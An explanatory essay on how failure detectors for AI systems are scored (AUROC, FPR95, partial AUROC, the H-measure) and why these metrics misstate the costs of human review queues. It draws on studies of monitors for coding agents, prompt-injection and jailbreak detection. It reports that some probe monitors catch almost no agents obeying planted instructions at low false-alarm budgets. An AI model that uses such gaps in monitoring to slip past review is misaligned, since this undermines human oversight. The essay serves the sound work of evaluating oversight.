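# Do failure-detection metrics reflect the real costs of human review queues?

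## How a review queue works and how failure detectors are scored

A failure detector tries to identify which outputs or actions of an AI system are wrong or harmful. It gives each case a suspicion score, and people review the most suspicious cases and decide whether to stop them. Coding agents (AI systems that run commands and edit files on their own) often work under this kind of review, which also suits systems that read financial documents, moderate content or sort security alerts.

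Researchers compare failure detectors with a few standard metrics. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots failures caught against false alarms, FPR95 is an error rate at one fixed point on that curve, and AURC averages the error rate among unreviewed cases over every possible threshold. The people who run a review queue worry instead about how many hours reviewing takes, how long cases wait, whether reviewers still read carefully late in the day, and which failures get missed. A detector can score better on the researchers' metrics and still make these problems worse.

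### From the AI's action to the reviewer's decision

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a directory on a company server. The user may want that, or the directory may hold the only copy of someone's work. A *failure* is a wrong or harmful output or action that a reviewer should stop. Every other case is a *sound* case. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are failures.

The detector scores the command before it runs. The score can come from, for example, the AI's own confidence, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (a "probe"), or a second model that reads the proposed action. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, count any function as a detector if its continuous output is meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions. Turan (2026), *Oversight Has a Capacity*,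 uses a typical mixture, in which fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model rates the rest for risk from 0 to 100.

To use the score, someone has to pick a *threshold*. The system *escalates* any case that scores above it, which means sending the case to a human reviewer instead of letting it through. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system lets through without review, so it equals one minus the escalation rate.

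Escalation rates vary widely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox (a restricted environment where the agent can do little damage). The other 720 would each have needed a user's approval under the manual setting. OpenAI instead gave them to a second AI agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex stopped to ask the user in only three cases. At the low end, the trade outlet IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for its staff to review. Many of those came from employees deliberately testing the system.

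An escalated case then joins a queue. The *review budget* is the number of cases that reviewers can examine in a given time, and it is usually tight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that review capacity in large organisations was already scarce before agents began producing code changes. If more cases arrive than the budget allows, cases wait, reviewers hurry, or someone raises the escalation threshold.

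Finally, a person reviews the case and may get it wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) distinguishes four results of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The important quantity at this stage is the *reviewer catch rate*, the share of escalated failures that the reviewer recognises and stops.

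So stopping a failure takes two successes in a row:

failures stopped = failures × detector's catch rate × reviewer catch rate

where the detector's *catch rate* is the share of failures that it escalates. If a detector escalates 80% of failures and reviewers recognise 90% of those, 72% of failures get stopped. The standard metrics deal with the detector's part only. They also treat the two parts as independent, in effect, although a detector that floods the queue may well lower the reviewers' catch rate.

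People may not agree on what counts as a failure. Turan had a language model play three reviewers (cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded) and label the same 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for real ones, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But any catch rate is measured against somebody's labels, so in borderline work a different labeller would produce a different rate.

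### The reject option and its descendants

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of a machine that declines to answer to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow and gives what is now called Chow's rule. Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs λ, and the machine's best answer is right with probability *p*. Answering then costs 1 − *p* on average, so the machine should reject whenever *p* is below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.05, it answers only when it is at least 95% sure. The same trade-off can be expressed as a *miss cost*, the harm of one failure let through, measured in units of the cost of one review. Here the miss cost is 1/λ, or 20.

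*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection in an optimal system. The rejection rule is hard to fault if its demanding assumptions hold. It needs a trustworthy probability for every case, and it penalizes every rejection equally, however many cases are already waiting.

According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper also solved the problem in which rejection carries no penalty but the machine may reject only a limited share of cases. This version is closer to a real queue, since it fits situations with a review budget, where the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the rejected inputs. Later theorists mostly worked on the version with a fixed penalty for each rejection, and the literature on the capped version stayed fairly thin. *Optimal strategies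 for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes another formulation, proposed by Pietraszek in 2005, which avoids having to set a penalty. In it, the classifier answers as many cases as it can while keeping the error rate among answered cases within a chosen limit.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two main reasons for a model to reject a case. The model may be unable to recover the right answer in some region, perhaps because the inputs lack the necessary information (ambiguity), or the case may look unlike anything in the training data (novelty). The distinction matters when choosing a detector, because one that examines only the input, and not what the model did with it, typically suits novelty alone and will tend to pass a familiar-looking case that the model got wrong.

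*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the name "selective classification" for this field and studied the trade-off between coverage and risk, defined as the average loss on the cases the machine accepts. When every error counts equally, this is the *selective risk*, the error rate among accepted cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the *generalized risk*, the share of all cases that are both failures and accepted, which equals selective risk times coverage. If a system accepts 500 of 1,000 cases and 10 of those are failures, the selective risk is 2% and the generalized risk is 1%.

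A system that escalates doubtful cases may have to escalate everything to eliminate errors. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a data distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every case. This is a theoretical worst case, but Turan's guard had a similar result on its 125 hard actions, where it had to escalate roughly 100% of the safe actions to miss no dangerous ones.

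Failure detection entered deep learning largely through Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They tested whether a neural network assigns a lower probability to its chosen answer when that answer is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their network misclassified about 5% of the test images, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 80%. The confidence was badly off as a probability but still useful for ranking answers, since a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time.

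This changed what researchers measured. Chow's rule uses a probability and a cost to set a threshold, but a score that only ranks cases can't be used this way. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, which "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". This is reasonable for comparing methods when nobody knows how they will be used, but the main reported metric then leaves out the threshold, which is the only setting through which costs and reviewer capacity enter the system.

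Jaeger and colleagues found that the field had since split into four research communities, each with its own metrics and baselines, though all claimed to prevent "silent failures", meaning errors that nobody flags. Some tested whether a detector could spot unusual inputs rather than inputs the classifier had got wrong. When Jaeger and colleagues compared the methods on the same tests, a simple confidence score like the one Hendrycks and Gimpel had used performed best overall.

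### The confusion matrix and the ROC curve

Once a threshold is set, every case falls into one cell of a two-by-two table called the *confusion matrix*. Failure is the "positive" class, as disease is in a medical test. An escalated failure is a true positive, and an escalated sound case is a false positive, or false alarm. A failure that is not escalated is a false negative, or miss, and a sound case that is not escalated is a true negative.

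Three ratios come from this table. The catch rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is true positives divided by all failures. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is false positives divided by all sound cases. *Precision* is true positives divided by all escalated cases, which is the chance that an escalated case is a real failure. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, but the two have different denominators and, when failures are rare, very different values.

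Each threshold produces a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, together called the *operating point*. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves one unchanged. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the catch rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) across all thresholds. The name comes from radar. Engineers used such plots around the Second World War to tell real objects from false blips, and medical researchers adopted them in the early 1970s, according to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*.

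Every ROC curve starts at (0, 0), where the system escalates nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it escalates everything. A detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal between them, and a good one bends towards the top left corner. Each point on the curve corresponds to a possible threshold for escalating cases. The curve doesn't show how many failures there are or how many cases the reviewers have time for.

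### Two detectors and 300 reviews

Take an AI system that carries out 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are failures and 9,900 are sound. Reviewers can examine 300 cases a day. The operator has to choose between two detectors, A and B, whose ROC curves join these points (false-alarm rate first, then catch rate) by straight lines:

- Detector A: (0, 0), (0.02, 0.30), (0.10, 0.80), (0.20, 0.95), (1, 1)
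- Detector B: (0, 0), (0.02, 0.70), (0.10, 0.80), (0.50, 0.95), (1, 1)

The numbers are invented, and real curves are smoother. A straight stretch means the detector does not usefully rank the cases in that band of scores, so picking among them by score is no better than picking at random.

To find what the budget buys, convert rates into cases:

cases escalated = 9,900 × false-alarm rate + 100 × catch rate

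At a false-alarm rate of 0.02, detector A escalates 198 sound cases and 30 failures, which leaves 72 of the 300 reviews. The next band on A's curve holds 842 cases, 50 of them failures, so the remaining reviews find about 4 more failures, for a total of about 34. At the same false-alarm rate, detector B escalates 198 sound cases and 70 failures, which leaves 32 reviews. Its next band holds only 10 failures in 802 cases, so those reviews add less than half a failure on average, and B's total stays at about 70.

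| With 300 reviews a day | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures escalated (true positives) | 34 | 70 |
| Sound cases escalated (false positives) | 266 | 230 |
| Failures let through (false negatives) | 66 | 30 |
| Sound cases let through (true negatives) | 9,634 | 9,670 |
| Precision | 11% | 23% |
| Selective risk | 0.68% | 0.31% |
| Generalized risk | 0.66% | 0.30% |

For comparison, 300 cases drawn at random would contain about 3 failures. Both detectors catch far more than that, and B catches twice as many as A for the same labour. Coverage is 97% with either detector.

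With more reviewers, the order reverses. The two curves meet at (0.10, 0.80), which takes 990 + 80 = 1,070 reviews a day, and above that number A catches more failures. At 2,075 reviews, A catches 95 failures and B about 84, so which detector is better depends on the number of reviews. B ranks most of the failures at the very top and scatters the rest widely, while A ranks fewer at the very top but places nearly all of them in the upper fifth.

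### The four costs of running the queue

The number of failures caught at 300 reviews is accurate only if reviewers finish all 300 in time and recognise every failure among them. An operator can't count on either, and would need to consider four costs before choosing B.

*Workload* is the most visible. If a review takes five minutes, 300 reviews a day take 25 hours of staff time, and with detector A about 22 of those hours go on sound cases. *Delay* arises because a reviewer busy with one case isn't available for the next. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow where people check AI drafts, and points out that each additional minute of review holds up all the work waiting behind it. The burden of a review therefore depends on how long the queue is, which Chow's fixed λ leaves out.

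*Fatigue* is harder to observe. Reviewers who see one false alarm after another may lose attention and start approving by habit, which is called *alert fatigue*. If they do, the reviewer catch rate falls but the detector's metrics don't change. *Missed harm* is the total of the failures the detector lets through and those the reviewers approve by mistake, each weighted by its miss cost. With a miss cost of 20, the 66 failures that A lets through count as much as 1,320 reviews, and the 30 that B lets through count as much as 600.

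Operators can observe some of this directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, review time per case, the escalation rate and how often reviewers override the AI. It also recommends planting known failures in the queue to test whether reviewers notice them. Together these give a fair picture of workload, delay and fatigue. They don't measure missed harm, because a failure that the detector lets through never enters the queue. To measure that, someone must also check a sample of the unreviewed cases.

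## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC, usually the first number in a comparison of failure detectors, includes none of these four costs. It is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ greatly in how useful they are to people who review 300 cases a day.

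### How to read an AUROC

AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound case, with a tie counting as half. Hendrycks and Gimpel were reporting an AUROC when they found that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 93% of the time. AUROC also equals the average catch rate if every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, as Hand (2009) explains in *Measuring classifier performance*.

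Straight lines join the points on the curves for detectors A and B, so the area of each strip under a curve is its width times its average height. Detector A's first strip is 0.02 wide and rises from 0 to 0.30, so its average height is 0.15 and its area is 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003.

| False-alarm rates | Area under A | Area under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
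| 0.10 to 1 | 0.8675 | 0.8375 |
| Whole curve (AUROC) | 0.9145 | 0.9045 |

Detector A has a higher AUROC than detector B, about 0.915 against 0.905. Each day's 100 failures and 9,900 sound cases form 990,000 pairs, and A ranks 9,900 more of them correctly than B does. Yet with 300 reviews, B catches 70 failures and A catches 34.

### Where A's lead comes from

Three hundred reviews can't produce a false-alarm rate above about 3%, because there are 9,900 sound cases. AUROC also includes the area over the other 97% of the horizontal axis. Up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, the area under B's curve is 0.020 larger than the area under A's. Above 10%, A's area is 0.030 larger, so A has the higher AUROC by 0.010, although an operator would need more than 1,070 reviews a day to reach that range.

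Counting pairs also shows that AUROC can rise more from a change that doesn't help reviewers than from one that does. Suppose a new version of a detector moves one failure from behind half of the sound cases to behind a fifth of them. This puts 2,970 more pairs in the right order, but 1,980 sound cases are still ahead of that failure, so no reviewer will see it. Moving a different failure from behind 990 sound cases to behind 99 brings it within the review budget but corrects only 891 pairs. The first change therefore raises AUROC more than three times as much as the second.

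Hand also interprets AUROC for someone who will review a fixed share of all cases but doesn't yet know what share. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average catch rate is half the base rate, plus AUROC times the share of sound cases. That comes to 91% for A and 90% for B. These averages would be useful to an operator whose budget was as likely to be 9,000 reviews a day as 300.

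AUROC doesn't depend on the number of failures either. If the system produced 1 failure a day instead of 100, both AUROCs would stay the same, but nearly every escalated case would be a false alarm. AUROC also doesn't depend on how much harm each failure does. A pair counts the same whether its failure is a badly named file or a deleted database.

In principle, AUROC reveals very little about the part of the ROC curve that a review queue uses. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that one operating point doesn't determine AUROC, and AUROC doesn't determine the operating point either. If a ROC curve is known only to never fall and to have an area of 0.915, its catch rate at a 2% false-alarm rate could be anything from 0 to 93%. Real curves are less extreme, so how much AUROC leaves out in practice has to be measured.

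### AUROC and catch rates in real detectors

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured it for monitors that read a language model's internal activations. There were four settings, each with its own kind of "positive" case for the monitor to find:

- high-stakes requests, in a dataset called Models Under Pressure;
- requests that a small Llama model will refuse, predicted before it writes a word;
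- cases in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, where an agent has just read a tool's output containing planted instructions and will go on to obey them;
- web tasks in a customer-management program that the agent will fail.

Only the last two settings involve failures of an AI system, but the arithmetic is the same for all four. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses the visible text, a probe on the activations, and a combination of the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate calibration cases and kept them fixed during testing. Each threshold was strict enough to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within a limit of 5% or 10%.

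| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Catch rate, 5% budget | Catch rate, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text only | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes requests | Combined | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text only | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals | Combined | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | Averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Web tasks | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

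The monitors in the first two rows have AUROCs that differ by less than 0.02, but one catches 38% of the positive cases and the other catches 64%. Someone who looked only at AUROC might well decide that access to the activations wasn't worth the trouble.

The 64% catch rate would have been higher with a threshold that used the full 5% false-alarm allowance. Gao had only 69 negative cases for calibration and so had to set a very cautious threshold, which produced a false-alarm rate of just 0.7% on the test. The cautious threshold explains fewer of the misses on refusals. A looser threshold, aimed at 5% without the 95% guarantee, raised the activation probe's catch rate there only from 72% to 75%, so most of the missed cases had unremarkable scores. Some of the refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that had not, the combined monitor still had an AUROC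 of 0.943 and caught 71%.

The result for planted instructions is the most dramatic but has the weakest support. The monitor caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget, which is compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 9%. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 positives, and so labels the result insufficiently supported. The test also covered only one agent model and one type of attack.

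Comparing the 0.922 to the zero is also a problem because the AUROC describes single attempts, while the zero describes whole cases. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and grouped the attempts, so a single safe attempt with a high score made the whole case a false alarm. Those repeated chances for a false alarm push the threshold up. For the three monitors where Gao calculated AUROC on whole cases, it was about 0.8, which is much less reassuring than 0.922, and they did about as badly at detection, catching one or two of the 38.

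The web setting had too few negative cases to set any threshold. Gao claims only that a good ranking score doesn't by itself establish that a monitor can run a usable alarm. Gao does not conclude that such monitors always fail, and points out that activations clearly improved the catch rate in two settings.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap under a stricter limit. It tested four detectors that examine a model's internals for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals, using four chat models and twelve families of attack. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17% of attacks on average when the false-alarm rate was capped at 1%. A simple linear probe on the same chat model had a lower AUROC, 0.938, but caught 42%, the most of any detector.

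Their baseline, a filter that only checks whether a prompt's text is improbable, had an average AUROC of 0.574 on the model Llama-2, not much better than guessing. Yet at the 1% budget it caught 17% of attacks, while a detector with an AUROC of 0.935 caught 12.5%. The filter did extremely well on certain attacks that append strange strings of text and badly on fluent ones, so its ranking was poor overall but rather good among the highest-scoring prompts.

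The catch rate can also rise sharply with a small increase in the false-alarm rate. For one attack family on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues measured a catch rate of 11% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Nearly all of those attacks had scores just below the first threshold. The AUROC for this family was 0.942, which would be consistent with either catch rate. All the attacks had already been published, and an attacker who knew about the detector would probably evade it more often.

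### The dispute over hidden costs

AUROC includes irrelevant thresholds, but Hand's more fundamental objection is that it weights the possible costs of errors differently for different detectors. Suppose a missed failure costs *k* times as much as a false alarm. For any *k*, some threshold minimizes the total cost. An operator who isn't sure of *k* can assign weights to several values, find the lowest cost for each, and take the weighted average. Hand proved that AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but with weights that come from the detector's own scores. He likens comparing two detectors by AUROC to comparing one person's height in inches with another's in centimetres.

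The curves for A and B determine their weights. Escalating a band of cases is worthwhile when *k* is larger than the number of sound cases per failure in that band. Each band therefore corresponds to the value of *k* equal to that ratio, and its weight is its share of all cases.

| Band of scores | Detector A: *k* (weight) | Detector B: *k* (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 6.6 (2%) | 2.8 (3%) |
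| Second | 16 (8%) | 79 (8%) |
| Third | 66 (10%) | 264 (40%) |
| Least suspicious | 1,584 (79%) | 990 (50%) |

In Hand's reading, an operator who compares these detectors by AUROC mostly assumes that a miss is as bad as 1,584 false alarms for detector A, but as bad as 990 or 264 for detector B. Yet the harm of deleting someone's only copy of their work doesn't depend on which detector the operator uses.

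Hand's alternative, the *H-measure*, gives every detector the same weights. It rescales the cost ratio to *c* = *k*/(*k* + 1), which runs from 0 to 1. By default, the weights follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at *c* = 0.5, where a miss and a false alarm count equally. H is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the base rate.

Detector A has an H of about 0.01 and B about 0.08. These scores rank the detectors correctly for a budget of 300 reviews, but they make both look almost worthless. This is because the default weighting puts less than 3% of its weight on cost ratios above nine to one, and at a 1% base rate an operator with a lower ratio would escalate almost nothing. Hand admits that the default is partly arbitrary and recommends that operators use their own weights if they have them. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification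 performance* (2012) revises the default for heavily unbalanced data. An operator would be unwise to rely on the original default when failures are grave.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri gave the main reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011). They accept the mathematics but reject the assumption that the operator always picks the best threshold for the costs. Many users don't know how to find that threshold, and the best one on one dataset may be poor on the next. If the operator instead uses a randomly chosen case's score as the threshold, and all values of *c* are equally likely, the expected cost falls linearly as AUROC rises and the weights no longer depend on the detector. They also show that H is a close variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and consider H's Beta(2,2) weights at least as arbitrary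 as equal weights.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) argue in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* that a model has no expected cost until someone specifies how the threshold will be set. One of their examples compares a naive Bayes model, with an AUROC of 0.791, to a decision tree with 0.671. If the threshold stays at 0.5, the tree has the lower expected cost (0.375 against 0.510). If the operator instead adjusts the share of flagged cases to the costs, naive Bayes does better (0.188 against 0.248). They also complain that many machine-learning researchers had misread Hand as showing that AUROC is fundamentally flawed, when the objection applied only to thresholds chosen to minimise cost.

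In their rejoinder, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) consider screening in which an operator can investigate only a certain share of cases, the situation closest to a review queue. Each detector then needs its own threshold to select that share, and they agree that AUROC is coherent here. They object that AUROC treats screening almost nobody and screening almost everybody as equally likely. If the operator already knows the share, they recommend counting the errors at that share.

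*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), written from outside the dispute over AUROC's coherence, finds Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary and AUROC of limited value. The dispute hardly matters for a queue with 300 reviews and 10,000 cases, because the share reviewed is 3% and no one in the dispute claims that an average over all possible shares is the best guide to performance at 3%.

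### Measuring only the low false-alarm rates

One remedy is *partial AUROC*, the area under the ROC curve within a chosen range of false-alarm rates, usually from 0 up to some cap. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) recommends it for applications such as advertising, where irrelevant advertisements put users off. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) describes it in terms of pairs, as the chance that a random failure outscores a sound case drawn only from the highest-scoring sound cases. With a cap of 3%, those are the day's 297 most suspicious sound cases.

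For that cap, the partial area is 0.0063 for A and 0.0141 for B. These numbers are easier to interpret when divided by the width of the range, which gives an average catch rate of 21% for A and 47% for B. A formula by McClish, included in the package *pROC*, instead rescales the area so that guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On that scale, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.73.

Partial AUROC is still an average over false-alarm rates up to the cap, so the cap needs to be chosen carefully. With a cap of 0.20, B has the larger partial area (0.149 against 0.135), even though A catches 95% of failures at that false-alarm rate and B only 84%. B has the larger partial area for every cap up to about 0.37. Averaging over a range and measuring at a single false-alarm rate can also lead to different conclusions on real data. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced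 data* describes McClish's comparison of CT scans read with and without the patient's history. The two curves differed significantly at a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

Gao trained a refusal monitor to maximise partial AUROC up to a 10% false-alarm rate. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget its catch rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing by full AUROC would have meant keeping the monitor that performed worse at that budget. The method isn't reliable, however. Gao had seen the test results before trying it, and a version aimed at the 5% budget cut the catch rate from 72% to 57%.

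The simpler remedy is to report the catch rate at one low false-alarm rate. At a 2% false-alarm rate, detector A catches 30% of failures and B catches 70%. These figures are much closer than either AUROC to the catch rates with 300 reviews (34% and 70%). For deployment, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate as the main figure, separately for each kind of attack, with AUROC as a supplement.

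A single point on the ROC curve depends on far fewer cases than AUROC does. With 100 failures in the test set, a catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. A single point also applies to only one review budget. The two detectors both catch 80% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%, so a comparison there would miss the difference between them at 300 reviews. The false-alarm rate should therefore be based on the review budget and the expected number of sound cases, since a round number used in other papers may be far from the rate that budget allows.

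### When AUROC is the right number

AUROC is most useful early on, when researchers are comparing scores and don't yet know where a detector will run or how many people will review its alerts. Anyone with the same scores and labels gets the same AUROC, without guessing at costs.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022) mentions this property as part of AUROC's appeal in medicine, but also notes doubts about its usefulness in the clinic. The property helps in failure detection because failures are rare, so researchers often build test sets in which they are common. An AUROC from a test set that is half failures can still apply to a system where 1% of cases are failures, while precision from that test set can't. But the AUROC applies only if the test set contains the same kinds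 of failures and sound cases as real use, which is hard to achieve in a benchmark.

If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's at every point, it has the higher AUROC and is also the better choice at any threshold. This is uncommon. Hand cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found that a single classifier was best throughout on only one dataset. The curves of similar detectors usually cross, as those of A and B do, so it helps to plot them before choosing. A low AUROC isn't a safe reason to discard a detector either. Selecting by AUROC would have discarded the improbable-text filter first, but it caught some attacks that detectors with much higher AUROCs missed.

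## FPR95 and its two opposite meanings

The best-known metric based on a single point of the ROC curve is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. To calculate it, researchers lower the threshold until the detector finds 95% of the positive cases, then report the share of negative cases it also labels positive. Lower values are better. But researchers don't agree on which cases are positive, so FPR95 measures false alarms in papers that treat failures as positive and missed failures in papers that treat sound cases as positive.

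### Where the metric came from

Computer-vision researchers used FPR95 early on for patch matching, in which a program decides whether two small pieces of different photographs show the same spot. *Working hard to know your neighbor's margins* (2017) reports FPR95 for a standard set of patches. It adds that a bug had led some papers to report the false discovery rate instead, the share of flagged cases that are false alarms. When detector A's threshold is set to catch 95% of failures, its false positive rate is 20% and its false discovery rate is 95%.

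The metric then became standard in *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data, such as a picture of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced a detector called ODIN and treated familiar images as the positive class. It defined the metric as the chance that an unfamiliar image is "misclassified as positive (in-distribution)" when the detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, the detector flags 5% of familiar images, and the metric is the share of unfamiliar images it misses.

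A year later, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) made unfamiliar images the positive class. Its FPR95 is the probability that "an in-distribution example (negative) raises a false alarm" when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies.

Both papers used the simple confidence score from Hendrycks and Gimpel as a baseline, on networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Liang and colleagues got an FPR95 of 34.7% in one test, which is the share of unfamiliar images the score missed. Hendrycks and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 34.9%, which is the share of familiar images it wrongly flagged. Because the two figures measure different errors, their similarity doesn't mean that the second result replicated the first.

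Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, sorted earlier papers by definition and found that they cite one another while switching between the two definitions without explanation. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that a well-known benchmark and a method paper published the same year both report "FPR@95" but define it differently. Some papers don't define the positive class. The confusion persists, with *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still using the ODIN definition.

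Both definitions refer to unfamiliar inputs, not failures. The network in Liang and colleagues' 34.7% test misclassified 4.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but a detector that flagged those errors would get no credit, because the images were familiar. Jaeger and colleagues object that this rewards detectors for letting familiar inputs through even when the classifier gets them wrong. Anyone who uses FPR95 for a review queue therefore has to replace "unfamiliar" with "failure" and choose a positive class.

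### A wins on one definition and B on the other

For detectors A and B, the choice of positive class decides which one looks better.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures positive: sound cases flagged when 95% of failures are caught | 20% | 50% |
| Reviews a day at that threshold | 2,075 | 5,045 |
| Sound cases positive: failures missed when 5% of sound cases are flagged | 51% | 26% |
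| Reviews a day at that threshold | 544 | 569 |

The first row comes directly from the ROC curves, which reach a 95% catch rate at false-alarm rates of 0.20 and 0.50. The third row uses a false-alarm rate of 0.05, which is three-eighths of the way from 0.02 to 0.10. At that rate, detector A catches 49% of failures and B catches 74%, so they miss 51% and 26%.

A paper could truthfully report either that A has an FPR95 of 20% and B has 50%, or that A has 51% and B has 26%. The second comparison, made at a 5% false-alarm rate, matches the result at 300 reviews a day, where B catches twice as many failures as A, because that rate is fairly close to what 300 reviews allow. The first comparison requires catching 95% of failures, which would take about seven times the available reviews with A and seventeen times with B.

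The two definitions also need different data. An operator can set a threshold that flags 5% of sound cases by using a sample of ordinary cases, which are plentiful. Setting one that catches 95% of failures requires a labelled collection of failures that resembles future ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise benchmarks for choosing a new threshold for each set of outliers, since a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs. They fixed ODIN's threshold to flag 5% of familiar images, and it missed 4% of the outliers in one set, 11% in another and 51% in a third. A catch rate measured on one kind of failure may therefore be a poor predictor of the catch rate on another.

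### Work saved over sampling

Document screening uses a measure closely related to FPR95. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a medical question, researchers may have to read thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant ones. A classifier can rank the abstracts so that people read only the most promising. In *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006), Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure of the work this saves. Their classifier reduced the reading for 11 of the 15 drug reviews they tested, and by at least half for three of them.

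The measure is called *work saved over sampling*, or WSS. At 95% recall (a catch rate of 95%, with relevant documents as the positive class), it is:

WSS = share of documents left unread − 0.05

WSS subtracts 5 percentage points because reading a random 95% of the documents would also find about 95% of the relevant ones and save 5% of the work. If the 10,000 cases in the example were abstracts, A would leave 7,925 unread, for a WSS of 74%, and B would leave 4,955, for a WSS of 45%.

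The highest possible WSS depends on the share of irrelevant documents, so averaging it over different reviews can mislead. Kusa (2024), in *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation*, rescales it so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. At a fixed recall, every model misses the same number of relevant documents and has the same 0.05 subtracted, so both terms cancel. This leaves the share of irrelevant documents that nobody has to read, which is the true negative rate. *An analysis of work saved over sampling* reports the same equivalence. Normalised WSS is therefore one minus FPR95 with failures as the positive class, or 80% for A and 50% for B.

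When Kusa compared seven models by their averages over the 15 drug reviews, normalising swapped the ranks of two models that had been almost tied (0.3351 and 0.3348). The correction therefore hardly matters in this case.

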